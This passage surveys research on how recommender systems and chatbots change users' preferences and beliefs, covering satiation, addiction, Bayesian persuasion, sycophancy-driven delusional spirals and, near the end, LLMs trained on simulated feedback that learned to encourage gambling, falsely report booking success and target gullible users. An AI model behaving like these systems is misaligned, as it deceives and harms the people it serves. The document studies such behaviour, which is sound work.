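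Jiang and colleagues had already partly answered this objection in their 2019 paper. They note that their results also hold if interest is bounded, with "degenerate" now meaning that interest gets ever closer to one end of its range. Whether interest grows to infinity then depends only on the scale used to measure it. Similarly, the chance of a click can never pass 100 per cent, however large the interest becomes. But the rescaled user still clicks on the same item practically every time and never tires of it, which Curmei and colleagues also regard as implausible.

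The two papers differ mainly on whether a strong interest keeps growing. An appendix to the 2019 paper considers a simple case in which each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it by k times its current value, plus a constant. If k is positive, strong interests grow faster than weak ones, without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at a finite level. The mere-exposure model is an example of the second case, because when one item is repeated, the user's rating of it follows exactly this equation with k = −γ. The papers therefore differ in the sign of k, and neither estimates it from data.

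The sign matters for a manipulation test because it determines whether the damage can be undone. If a mere-exposure user has been led to prefer one item, random recommendations make that preference fade at the same rate γ. But a user with self-reinforcing interests keeps clicking whenever the item comes up, and each click strengthens the interest.

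## How do models represent satiation, habit and addiction?

Someone who hears a favourite song five times in a row will usually want a rest from it, then enjoy it again next week. Models of satiation represent this by giving the user a separate level of boredom with each item, which rises when they get the item and falls when they don't. Neither mere exposure nor hedonic adaptation produces this pattern of tiring and recovery.

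### Satiation

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, build this into a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. Each item follows two equations:

next satiation = γ × (current satiation + 1 if the item was just shown) + noise

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

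Here b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment. With b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3 (values from one of the paper's illustrations) and no noise, an item shown at every step yields enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 over the first four steps. After two steps of rest, it yields 2.3.

Suppose a service has two such items, A and B, and six steps to fill:

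| Order | Enjoyment at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19, 0.09 | 5.9 |
| A A A B B B | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 10.5 |
| A B A B A B | 3, 3, 2.25, 2.25, 2.06, 2.06 | 14.6 |

Alternating items is best because every pair of showings of the same item carries a penalty, which halves with each extra step between them. The penalty is 1.5 for showings one step apart, 0.75 for two steps apart and 0.375 for three.

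Leqi and colleagues prove that if all items have the same parameters, the best policy cycles through them. A myopic policy also does this, because the item shown least recently is the most enjoyable one now. Planning helps when the items differ. Suppose λ is 1, γ is 0.5, and a fresh favourite yields 1.75 while a fresh alternative yields 1. Over three steps, a myopic policy shows the favourite in the first two and gets a total of 4. A policy that plans ahead shows the alternative in the second step and gets 4.25.

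The only harm in this model is boredom. The policy can't observe satiation directly, but it can infer it from the drop in enjoyment since the first showing, provided the reward measures enjoyment and not clicks. The policy gains no reward by changing the user, because an item's appeal never rises above its starting level. Good behavior with such users therefore doesn't show that a policy would avoid manipulation when manipulation was rewarded. The paper's algorithm may still bore users while it learns the parameters, because it starts by showing each item many times in a row to measure how fast the user tires of it.

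### Does the risk of losing users restrain a policy?

A bored user may also leave for good. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes users who depart with some probability whenever they don't click on a recommendation. The policy earns one point per click until the user leaves. Users belong to types that are hidden from the policy. In the paper's example, with the two categories labelled economics and sports, 40 per cent of users are type X, who click on 50 per cent of economics articles and 40 per cent of sports articles. The rest are type Y, who click on 28 per cent of economics articles and 39 per cent of sports articles. In this example, all users leave at the first article they don't click.

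Showing only sports gets 0.650 clicks per user, and showing only economics gets 0.633. The best policy starts with sports and switches to economics around the seventh article. By then, the user's clicks have raised the probability of type X from 40 to 44 per cent, enough to justify the switch. This policy gains less than 0.0001 clicks per user over showing only sports, because few users stay that long.

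These users' tastes never change. Suppose that the prank-clip viewer, whose tastes do change, can leave too. If she quits at the first video she doesn't click on, a service that offers only documentaries gets 1 click on average, and one that offers only prank clips gets 0.27, because she nearly always leaves before she comes to like them. If she instead has a one in ten chance of quitting after each video she doesn't click on, documentaries get 10 clicks on average and prank clips about 25. She then stays long enough to become a fan of prank clips about half the time, and a fan gives the service four times as many clicks as a documentary viewer, because she clicks more often and stays longer. Over a fixed number of videos, a fan would give only 1.6 times as many.

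The risk of departure therefore protects impatient users from being changed, but makes changing patient users more profitable. It also doesn't protect someone who keeps clicking but would be better off leaving. Departing bandits can't represent such a person, because the only harm in the model is a poor recommendation, which the policy can observe as a missing click or a departure. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that the model stays the same if the reward is measured from the user's side, as the number of articles read or clicked.

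### Suggesting breaks

Some platforms let users set reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when a service that wants more engagement should suggest breaks itself. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey:

change in visit rate = visit rate × (β × interest × (1 − p) − α)

change in interest = interest × (γ × (1 − interest) − δ × visit rate × (1 − p))

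Interest runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of visits at which the service suggests a break instead of showing an item. Interest brings people back, but each item they see uses some of it up. If left alone, visits and interest rise and fall in turn and gradually settle.

Suppose α/β is 0.25 and γ/δ is 10. Without breaks, the user settles at 7.5 visits per unit of time, with interest at 0.25. The value of p that maximizes long-run visits is 1 − 2α/β, or 0.5 here, and it raises visits to 10 and interest to 0.5. Whenever breaks increase visits at all, the best policy keeps interest at half its maximum. The same growth equation gives the same rule for fishing, where the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock at half its maximum size. As with the satisfaction of the chocolate-and-kale users of Mladenov and colleagues, the policy restores the user's interest only as far as doing so serves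 its objective.

The result also depends on what counts as engagement. These equations count all visits, including those at which the service suggests a break. The number of items the user sees falls from 7.5 to 5. Under the same equations, suggesting any breaks would lower that number, so a service rewarded for each item shown would never suggest a break.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on 1,000 simulated users built from the MovieLens 1M film ratings. They tried breaks at 5, 10 and 15 per cent of visits on other simulated users, then used the results to predict the best rate for each test user. This raised engagement by 5.98 per cent compared with no breaks, less than 1 per cent short of a policy given the users' true dynamics. It also beat a simple rule that imposed a break once consumption passed a threshold, by 5.74 per cent even at the rule's best threshold. At that threshold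 the rule barely raised engagement compared with no breaks, and at a slightly lower one it reduced engagement.

The harm in this model is exhausted interest, which the service can't observe directly but can estimate by experimenting with breaks. The paper assumes that well-being goes together with long-term engagement and doesn't model it separately, so the experiment can't test whether breaks make anyone better off.

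### Rational addiction

In addiction, past consumption makes the next helping more attractive instead of less. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled this in 1988 with a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and fades with abstinence. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, use this version:

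next stock = (1 − δ) × stock + consumption

utility now = a × consumption − ½ × b × consumption² + w × consumption × stock

The last term represents addiction: the larger the stock, the more the person gains from consuming now, and w sets the strength of this effect. Suppose a and b are 1, δ is 0.5 and w is 0.2, and the person thinks only of the present. Their consumption starts at 1 unit per step and levels off at 1.67. If w is 0.5 instead, their consumption never stops growing.

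The addict in Becker and Murphy's model looks further ahead, weighing the pleasure of consuming today against all the later effects, including a stronger desire to consume and lower well-being once the stock of past consumption has built up. The theory calls addiction rational because someone who takes up the habit has foreseen these effects and still prefers it. On this theory, heavy use is therefore not evidence of a mistake, and a policy that observes only consumption can't measure any harm the stock does to people's well-being.

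### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The theory does not easily explain why people say they regret the time they spend on an app. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain this regret by modelling the user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and benefits from the items until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants.

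Let q be the probability that the reflective self still wants more after an item, and p the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Let v be the average value of an item and W the value of what the user could be doing instead. For a user who opens the app:

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item. The reflective self foresees the overrun and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

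| p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (never opens the app) | 0 |

As p rises to 5/6, engagement doubles and the user's benefit falls to zero. A service that tracks session length records steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. It can't detect the problem from session length, because visits also last ten items on average when p is 0 and q is 0.9, but each of those visits is worth 10 to the user.

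The possibility of quitting limits the policy here, but the user still gains very little. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a service can vary only p, engagement is highest where the user's net benefit is exactly zero. They also show that some appeal to impulse can be good for users if the same items are more valuable. If v is 2 + p instead of 2 in the example, the net benefit is highest at p = 0.55, but engagement is highest at about 0.9, where the user again gains nothing.

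The service in this model tries to make its users happy, and its only mistake is treating long sessions as a sign of happiness. It doesn't change users' preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, unlike in Becker and Murphy's model, past use doesn't affect how much a user enjoys later items. A test that measures only changes in preferences would therefore miss the harm.

### Policies trained on users with habits

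Two related experiments trained recommenders on users who form habits. The earlier one, *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), models each user as a reinforcement learner with two parts. One repeats actions that were rewarded before, and the other plans ahead using a model of the world. Users can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or go on social media, where prolonged use can have unpleasant after-effects. The recommender is a bandit that chooses among four kinds of content and receives a reward when the user accepts its recommendation.

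The researchers ran 900 simulations for each setting. The recommender learned which content users found most rewarding, and so could draw them into addictive behaviour. Fewer users became addicted when planning had more weight, and many more did when users could not foresee the healthy state. However, the researchers counted every user who wasn't following the best strategy as addicted, including those who were just slow to learn.

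The later experiment, in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), defines addiction more narrowly. Users count as addicted if they choose short-term rewards too often within a 200-step period, and as balanced if they alternate between social media and healthy activities. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender built only for engagement, most users who found most content addictive became addicted. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left, and balanced use was rare.

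The researchers then paired an engagement module with a second module, which gains a point when users avoid content and loses one for prolonged use. Addiction fell, but many users eventually stopped using the service. Updating both modules after every interaction made balanced use more stable and reduced addiction across the user types. This design still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

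None of these recommenders plans ahead. They recommend whatever has recently produced the most reward, and users learn to consume it habitually, so shortening the policy's horizon would not have protected users. The second module helps because its designers decided that prolonged use is bad and made it observable. On a real service, the policy could measure a session's length but not its after-effects, and the user may have wanted a long session.

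### Separating usefulness from compulsion

Return visits may help distinguish useful content from content that appeals to impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that each session raises the chance of another visit both by creating an impulsive urge to return, which fades quickly, and by being useful, which has an effect that lasts longer. In their simulations, the urge fades four times as fast, leaving 2 per cent of it after one unit of time, compared with 37 per cent of the useful effect. They prove that, under certain conditions, enough records of visits reveal which content produces which effect. In a simulation with one user and 1,000 items, recommending by estimated usefulness served the user much better than maximising engagement.

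The method treats a lasting effect as a sign of usefulness, so it would count a lasting compulsion as useful. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a stock of past consumption that fades slowly would bring people back for months, and this method would recommend more of whatever built up that stock.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In its model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. Both affect choices and ratings, but the model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people reflect more when they rate.

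Suppose a viewer's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, so it scores 4.4. A prank clip, with 3 and 9, scores 6.6. If both are on offer, she picks the clip and gets an enrichment of 3. If the service leaves the clip out, she picks the documentary, as long as her alternative is scrolling elsewhere (1 and 6, for a score of 4). But if her alternative is studying for an exam (10 and 1, for a score of 4.6), the service helps her most by showing nothing more tempting than the documentary, because she then chooses to study.

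The harm here is lost enrichment, and the policy can estimate it only if users reflect more when rating than when choosing. Anwar and colleagues report that their recommender beat the alternatives on synthetic data and on MovieLens, but the users in their model have fixed values. When tastes can change, ratings have the same weakness as final reward, because Bob would rate conspiracy videos highly once he had been converted.

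Xu and colleagues tried to measure addiction from viewing records alone. They fitted the utility equation above to two datasets, one of about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform and the other from Kuaishou. In both, w was positive, and the pull of further watching peaked after 6.7 minutes in the volunteer data and 4.9 minutes in the Kuaishou data. They then trained a language model to predict how long users would watch, using the fitted equation as its reward. On the volunteer data, its error in predicting total viewing time per session was 11 per cent lower than that of the best alternative training method. When they reordered the videos to mix categories and promote less popular ones, the simulated peak moved from 6.7 to about 2.3 minutes and w became negative.

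Xu and colleagues conclude that variety reduces addiction, but their measure of utility is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. A positive w therefore means that people engage more after watching for a while, which could be due to compulsion or just a good run of videos. The earlier peak could mean that users were less addicted or that they liked the new selection less. The stock also resets to zero after an hour's break, so it can't represent a habit that builds up over months. Xu and colleagues suggest using the simulator commercially to find the point at which adult users tire and to schedule content that keeps them coming back without burning out.

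## Can a perfectly rational simulated user be manipulated?

The users in the last two sections mostly have some weakness that a designer gave them, such as a habit or a liking for whatever is familiar. Manipulation might seem to need one. To find out, researchers have built simulated users whose tastes never change and whose beliefs change only in response to evidence, by the amount that probability theory prescribes. The rule is called Bayesian updating:

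new odds of a claim = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then learns a fact that turns up 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false. Her odds rise to 1.5 to 1, so she now thinks the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. Learning the opposite would have lowered that to 40 per cent.

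When the evidence is something a speaker says, these probabilities depend on the speaker as well as the world. A good review means little from a critic who praises everything. So a rational user also needs a model of the speaker, a set of assumptions about what the speaker would say in each situation.

If her model is correct, she can't expect to be moved in either direction. In the example, she expects each fact half the time, and the average of 60 and 40 is 50. If she expected to be more convinced tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more convinced today. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. In the extreme case, someone who already knows the truth would expect informative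 evidence to move the user towards it.

### The prosecutor

A speaker can't shift a rational user's average belief, but can make a particular action more likely. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always found the truth, she would convict 30 defendants in 100.

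The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a less accurate investigation gets him more. He designs one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones. Each of these 60 has a one-half probability of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

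The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30 per cent, since it is 50 per cent for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. The prosecutor gains because she would have acquitted those 40 anyway, so he loses nothing by convincing her that they are innocent. For the innocent defendants alone, her average belief in guilt falls from 30 to 21 per cent, while their conviction rate rises from zero to 43 per cent.

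No investigation could convict more of the innocent than this. Across innocent defendants, a rational judge's odds of guilt can't rise on average. They start at 3 to 7, or 0.43, and she convicts only at odds of 1 or more, so she can convict at most 43 per cent of them. The same reasoning gives a general limit for any user with a correct model of the speaker:

chance of reaching a given confidence in a falsehood ≤ starting odds / odds at that confidence

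The judge is right in 70 of 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, whereas a full investigation would have made her right every time. The example assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and reports the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he couldn't gain more under other rules of communication, including ones that allow him to lie.

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) applies this reasoning to an emotional-support chatbot that is rewarded whenever a user keeps talking. Users want to talk only if they are likely enough to need support. With the prosecutor's numbers, the policy that earns the most reward tells all the users who need support, and three in seven of those who don't, that they need it. Pahuja and colleagues find that users of this lying chatbot are no worse off on average than they would be with no chatbot, but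 an honest chatbot would be better for them than either.

The paper also considers users who have some sense of whether they need support. If that sense is right 75 per cent of the time, and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine, it can lie to only one in seven of the users who don't need support. The paper reports that users' expected payoff stays the same, but its own formulas imply that they make the right choice 90 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent without that sense.

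### A model of delusional spiralling

People talk to chatbots for weeks, whereas the judge hears only one piece of evidence. In delusional spiralling, a user becomes confident in an outlandish belief over a long series of conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 documented cases. It uses a model to test whether sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, can cause delusional spiralling in a user who reasons perfectly.

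The user is unsure about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations the claim is always true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The bot privately collects two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
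3. The bot reports a fact. With probability π, it is sycophantic and chooses whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts each conversation 50 per cent confident in the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent confident in the falsehood.

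A naive user doesn't know about sycophancy and treats every reply as a true fact picked at random. Each reply that supports the falsehood multiplies her odds of believing it by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, her odds pass 99 to 1 once she has heard 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it. With an impartial bot, this happens by chance in less than 1 per cent of conversations.

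The table shows the results for a sycophantic bot that can make up facts and for one that must choose between its two true facts.

| User | Bot | Risk of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Above the impartial level from π = 0.1, rising to 50 per cent at π = 1 |
| Naive | Truthful | Lower, but still above the impartial level from π = 0.1 and rising with π |
| Informed | Fabricating | Much lower, above the impartial level from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from 0.6 |
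| Informed | Truthful | Lower than for naive users, but above the impartial level from π = 0.2 and rising with π |

At π = 1, the fabricating bot supports whatever the naive user says, so the truth has no influence and half the users end up believing the falsehood. At π = 0.5, the model's rules imply a spiral in about 30 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put real chatbots between 0.5 and 0.7. As a control, they tested a bot that makes random claims instead of agreeable ones. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every π above zero. A random falsehood pushes the user once, but a sycophantic one also makes her more likely to repeat the opinion in the next round, and the bot then supports it again.

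The truthful bot can do this too. When the user voices the falsehood, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, while the chance that both facts go against her when she voices the truth is only 16 per cent. If the bot is always sycophantic, then once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, most of the replies will support it, even though most facts don't. Under the same rules, about 15 per cent of conversations end in a spiral at π = 1, and about 5 per cent at π = 0.5. A bot with ten facts to choose from would nearly always find one that supported the user's view, so having to be truthful would hardly restrain it.

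The informed user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but doesn't know π. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the claim together. If a fabricating bot agrees with her nearly every time, she works out that it is sycophantic and stops learning from it. She is most at risk when π is moderate, because the bot then disagrees often enough to seem worth listening to. A truthful bot is harder to detect because its facts sometimes force it to disagree, and it is more dangerous to informed users than the fabricating bot.

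### How much of the danger comes from being rational?

Both kinds of user count as rational in this model because both apply Bayes' rule correctly. But it makes a large difference that only the informed user applies it to a correct description of the bot.

The limit from the judge's case also applies to these conversations. The user's starting odds are 1 to 1 and the threshold is 99 to 1, so a user with a correct model of the speaker can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, however long the conversation or skilled the bot. For the informed user, who is unsure of π, the limit applies to her average risk over all the values she considers possible. Her risk can exceed the limit at some values of π only if it is below the limit at others.

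The naive user has no such protection, and her risk reaches 50 per cent. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from mistaking a sycophant for an impartial source, and careful reasoning from that mistake doesn't help. The informed user still faces a small risk, which Chandra and colleagues argue matters at scale. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

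The protection also depends on how confident someone must be before they act. For a user who starts at even odds and acts at 60 per cent confidence, the limit is two in three. A person may need to be nearly certain before cutting ties with their family, but much less certain before skipping a flu shot.

Real people have some advantages over the ideal user that Chandra and colleagues regard as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic bot. They can ask a doctor about the claim instead of relying only on the bot, as the simulated user does. They might also notice when the bot repeats an argument, whereas the naive user treats every reply as new evidence.

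### Evidence made to fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), published in the same month, presents a similar model. Its simulated user also states a hypothesis drawn from her current beliefs. The chatbot generates an example as if that hypothesis were true, and she takes the example as evidence about the world.

Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure of hypothesis A and 40 per cent sure of the alternative, B. An example drawn from either hypothesis favours that hypothesis 60 per cent of the time. She names A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and the next example is drawn from the hypothesis she names. The chance that it favours A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. An example that favours A raises her belief in A to 69 per cent, and one that favours B lowers it to 50 per cent. Weighted by the chance of each outcome,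 her average belief is still 60 per cent. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, so a population of such users never gets closer to the truth.

Each user still becomes more certain. After enough rounds, about 60 per cent of these users will be sure of A and 40 per cent sure of B, regardless of which is true. Chandra and colleagues' bot at π = 1 has a stronger effect, because it always gives the most agreeable reply it can instead of a typical one. With this bot, the same user would hear support for A 60 per cent of the time, and her average belief would rise to 61.5 per cent after a single round.

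This result also depends on the user having a wrong model of the speaker. Batista and Griffiths say she is misled because she assumes the examples come from the real world. If she knew they were generated from her own guess, she would recognize that they were equally likely whether A or B was true, and she wouldn't update.

They tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds they told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100, and between rounds the chatbot showed them a new sequence. People tend to guess something too narrow, such as "increases by two". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so people can't discover their mistake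 from it.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Deliberate contradiction helped less than random sequences, and its advantage over confirmation in finding the rule could be due to chance. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the participants were reasoning like Bayesians, since anyone who simply trusts examples that match their guess would behave the same way. The puzzle was also abstract, with little at stake.

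### Do real users correct for flattery?

Whether these models apply to real people depends partly on how many are naive. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, decisions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with a chat than without one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

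Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect flattery and allow for it. If an adviser always shifts its estimate ten points towards your view, you can undo the shift and still learn from the estimate. Flattery then distorts decisions only if it is stronger than the user expects. Consistent with this, a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic brought people no closer together than having no chat did. The default chatbot also narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among those who used it less often (0.10). This could mean that experience makes users less naive.

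Their users know how large the slant is, whereas Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to infer it from the replies. The experiment also used a separate chat for each decision, so it can't show what happens to a belief that someone discusses with a chatbot for weeks.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines logs of real conversations that involved delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages and the people in 15 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but the conversations weren't a random sample, and a better fit doesn't show that the chatbots caused the beliefs.

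Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, turn the spiral into a continuous equation. In the symmetric case, with no bias towards truth or delusion, it is:

rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

H is the logarithm of the odds of the delusion, and sinh(H) grows much faster than H. The number r measures how strongly the user drifts back to being undecided, and a is the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her love of flattery. If a is below 2r, every belief fades. If a is above 2r, even a slight leaning grows until it settles at a fixed strength. For r = 0.5 and a = 2, that strength is about 90 per cent confidence in one view or the other. An informed user is almost completely safe in this model because Ghosh and colleagues define her as one whom flattery hardly affects. Her safety seems to contradict Chandra and colleagues, but it is an assumption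 of the model. The user also isn't strictly Bayesian, since her beliefs fade even when she receives no new evidence.

### A fixed rule is not an incentive

The bot in the spiralling model follows a hand-written rule, with no reward and no learning. It supports true opinions as readily as false ones. Chandra and colleagues point out that it isn't trying to convince the user of anything, and that the spiral emerges from the interaction. The model therefore shows that users are vulnerable to sycophancy, but it doesn't show that training would produce a policy that exploits them.

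Training could give the bot an incentive to manipulate the naive user, for example if the reward were her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, measured after the bot's reply. An agreeable reply would earn 0.6 in the first round but more than 0.99 once she was certain, so a long-horizon policy would earn more by making her certain of something, whether true or false. Her tastes would stay the same, so an experimenter could identify the harm by checking her belief against the truth.

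*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) does model an incentive, but nobody in its setup rewards agreement. A company sells an AI model that may be less reliable on the user's topic than advertised, and it wants the user to believe the model is as good as advertised. She knows the company's reporting policy and can check answers against the truth, but she doesn't know how reliable the AI model is on her topic.

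An honest answer based on weak evidence stays close to what the user already thought, while a more reliable source gives answers further from it. A company that wants to look reliable therefore gains by exaggerating, which is the opposite of sycophancy. This remains true if the user checks every answer, or any fixed share of them. But if she checks surprising answers often enough compared with unsurprising ones, the company does better by staying near her existing view, where errors are less likely to be found. In one example, an honest answer would give the AI model's evidence a weight of 0.3 against the user's prior view, but the company advertises a weight of 0.97. The user checks at most a quarter of answers and hardly ever checks unsurprising ones. The company's best policy is then to move about 85 per cent of answers towards what she already believed.

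Even so, the distortion does not have to mislead her about the topic. The policy keeps answers in their original order, so if she knew she was dealing with the less reliable model, she could work out the honest answer from each distorted one. A naive user could not do this, because they would take the answers at face value.

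## What do language models learn when trained against simulated people?

The sycophantic chatbots in the last section follow rules that researchers wrote by hand. To find out whether training produces such behaviour, researchers reward a language model based on the reactions of simulated people, usually played by a second language model. In training for approval, the model earns reward when a simulated person rates it highly or prefers it to a rival, and any manipulation is an unintended side effect. In training to persuade, the model earns reward for changing the simulated person's mind, so influence is the goal, but whether the model achieves it honestly is an open question.

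### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants to hear that it is fine | To encourage the habit |
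| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question gives away their politics | To agree with even extreme views |

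Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In therapy talk, each includes a short profile of the user that the chatbot can read, with their age, job, history and character traits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then plays the user and rates the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini does this for action advice. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, if it assigns a 60 per cent probability to a 6 and 40 per cent to an 8, the reward is 6.8.

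In each training cycle, the chatbot holds a batch of conversations, and the researchers label the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through safety training and behaved well at first, apart from some of its action advice. Within a few cycles, it behaved harmfully in all four environments. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same.

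In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy conversations, because many people with a gambling problem would rather have honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while advising everyone else appropriately.

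A model can raise its average rating by encouraging only gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, encouraging everyone gets an average rating of 2.14, giving everyone sound advice gets 7.92, and encouraging only the gameable users gets 8.02. A company looking at average ratings would hardly notice the last gain of a tenth of a point, but training can still lead the model to this strategy.

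Targeting works only if the chatbot can recognise its targets. With these ratings, it should encourage a user only when at least 55 per cent sure that the user is gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a cue must be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to make the chatbot that sure. The testbed has such cues because Claude wrote the two groups' profiles from different instructions, but real users may not differ so clearly.

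The cue can be arbitrary. In further experiments with equal numbers of both groups, when favourite colour was the only difference between the groups' profiles, the chatbot learned to target users whose favourite colour was red. When the two groups had identical opening messages, it had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of them but also with 20 per cent of the others.

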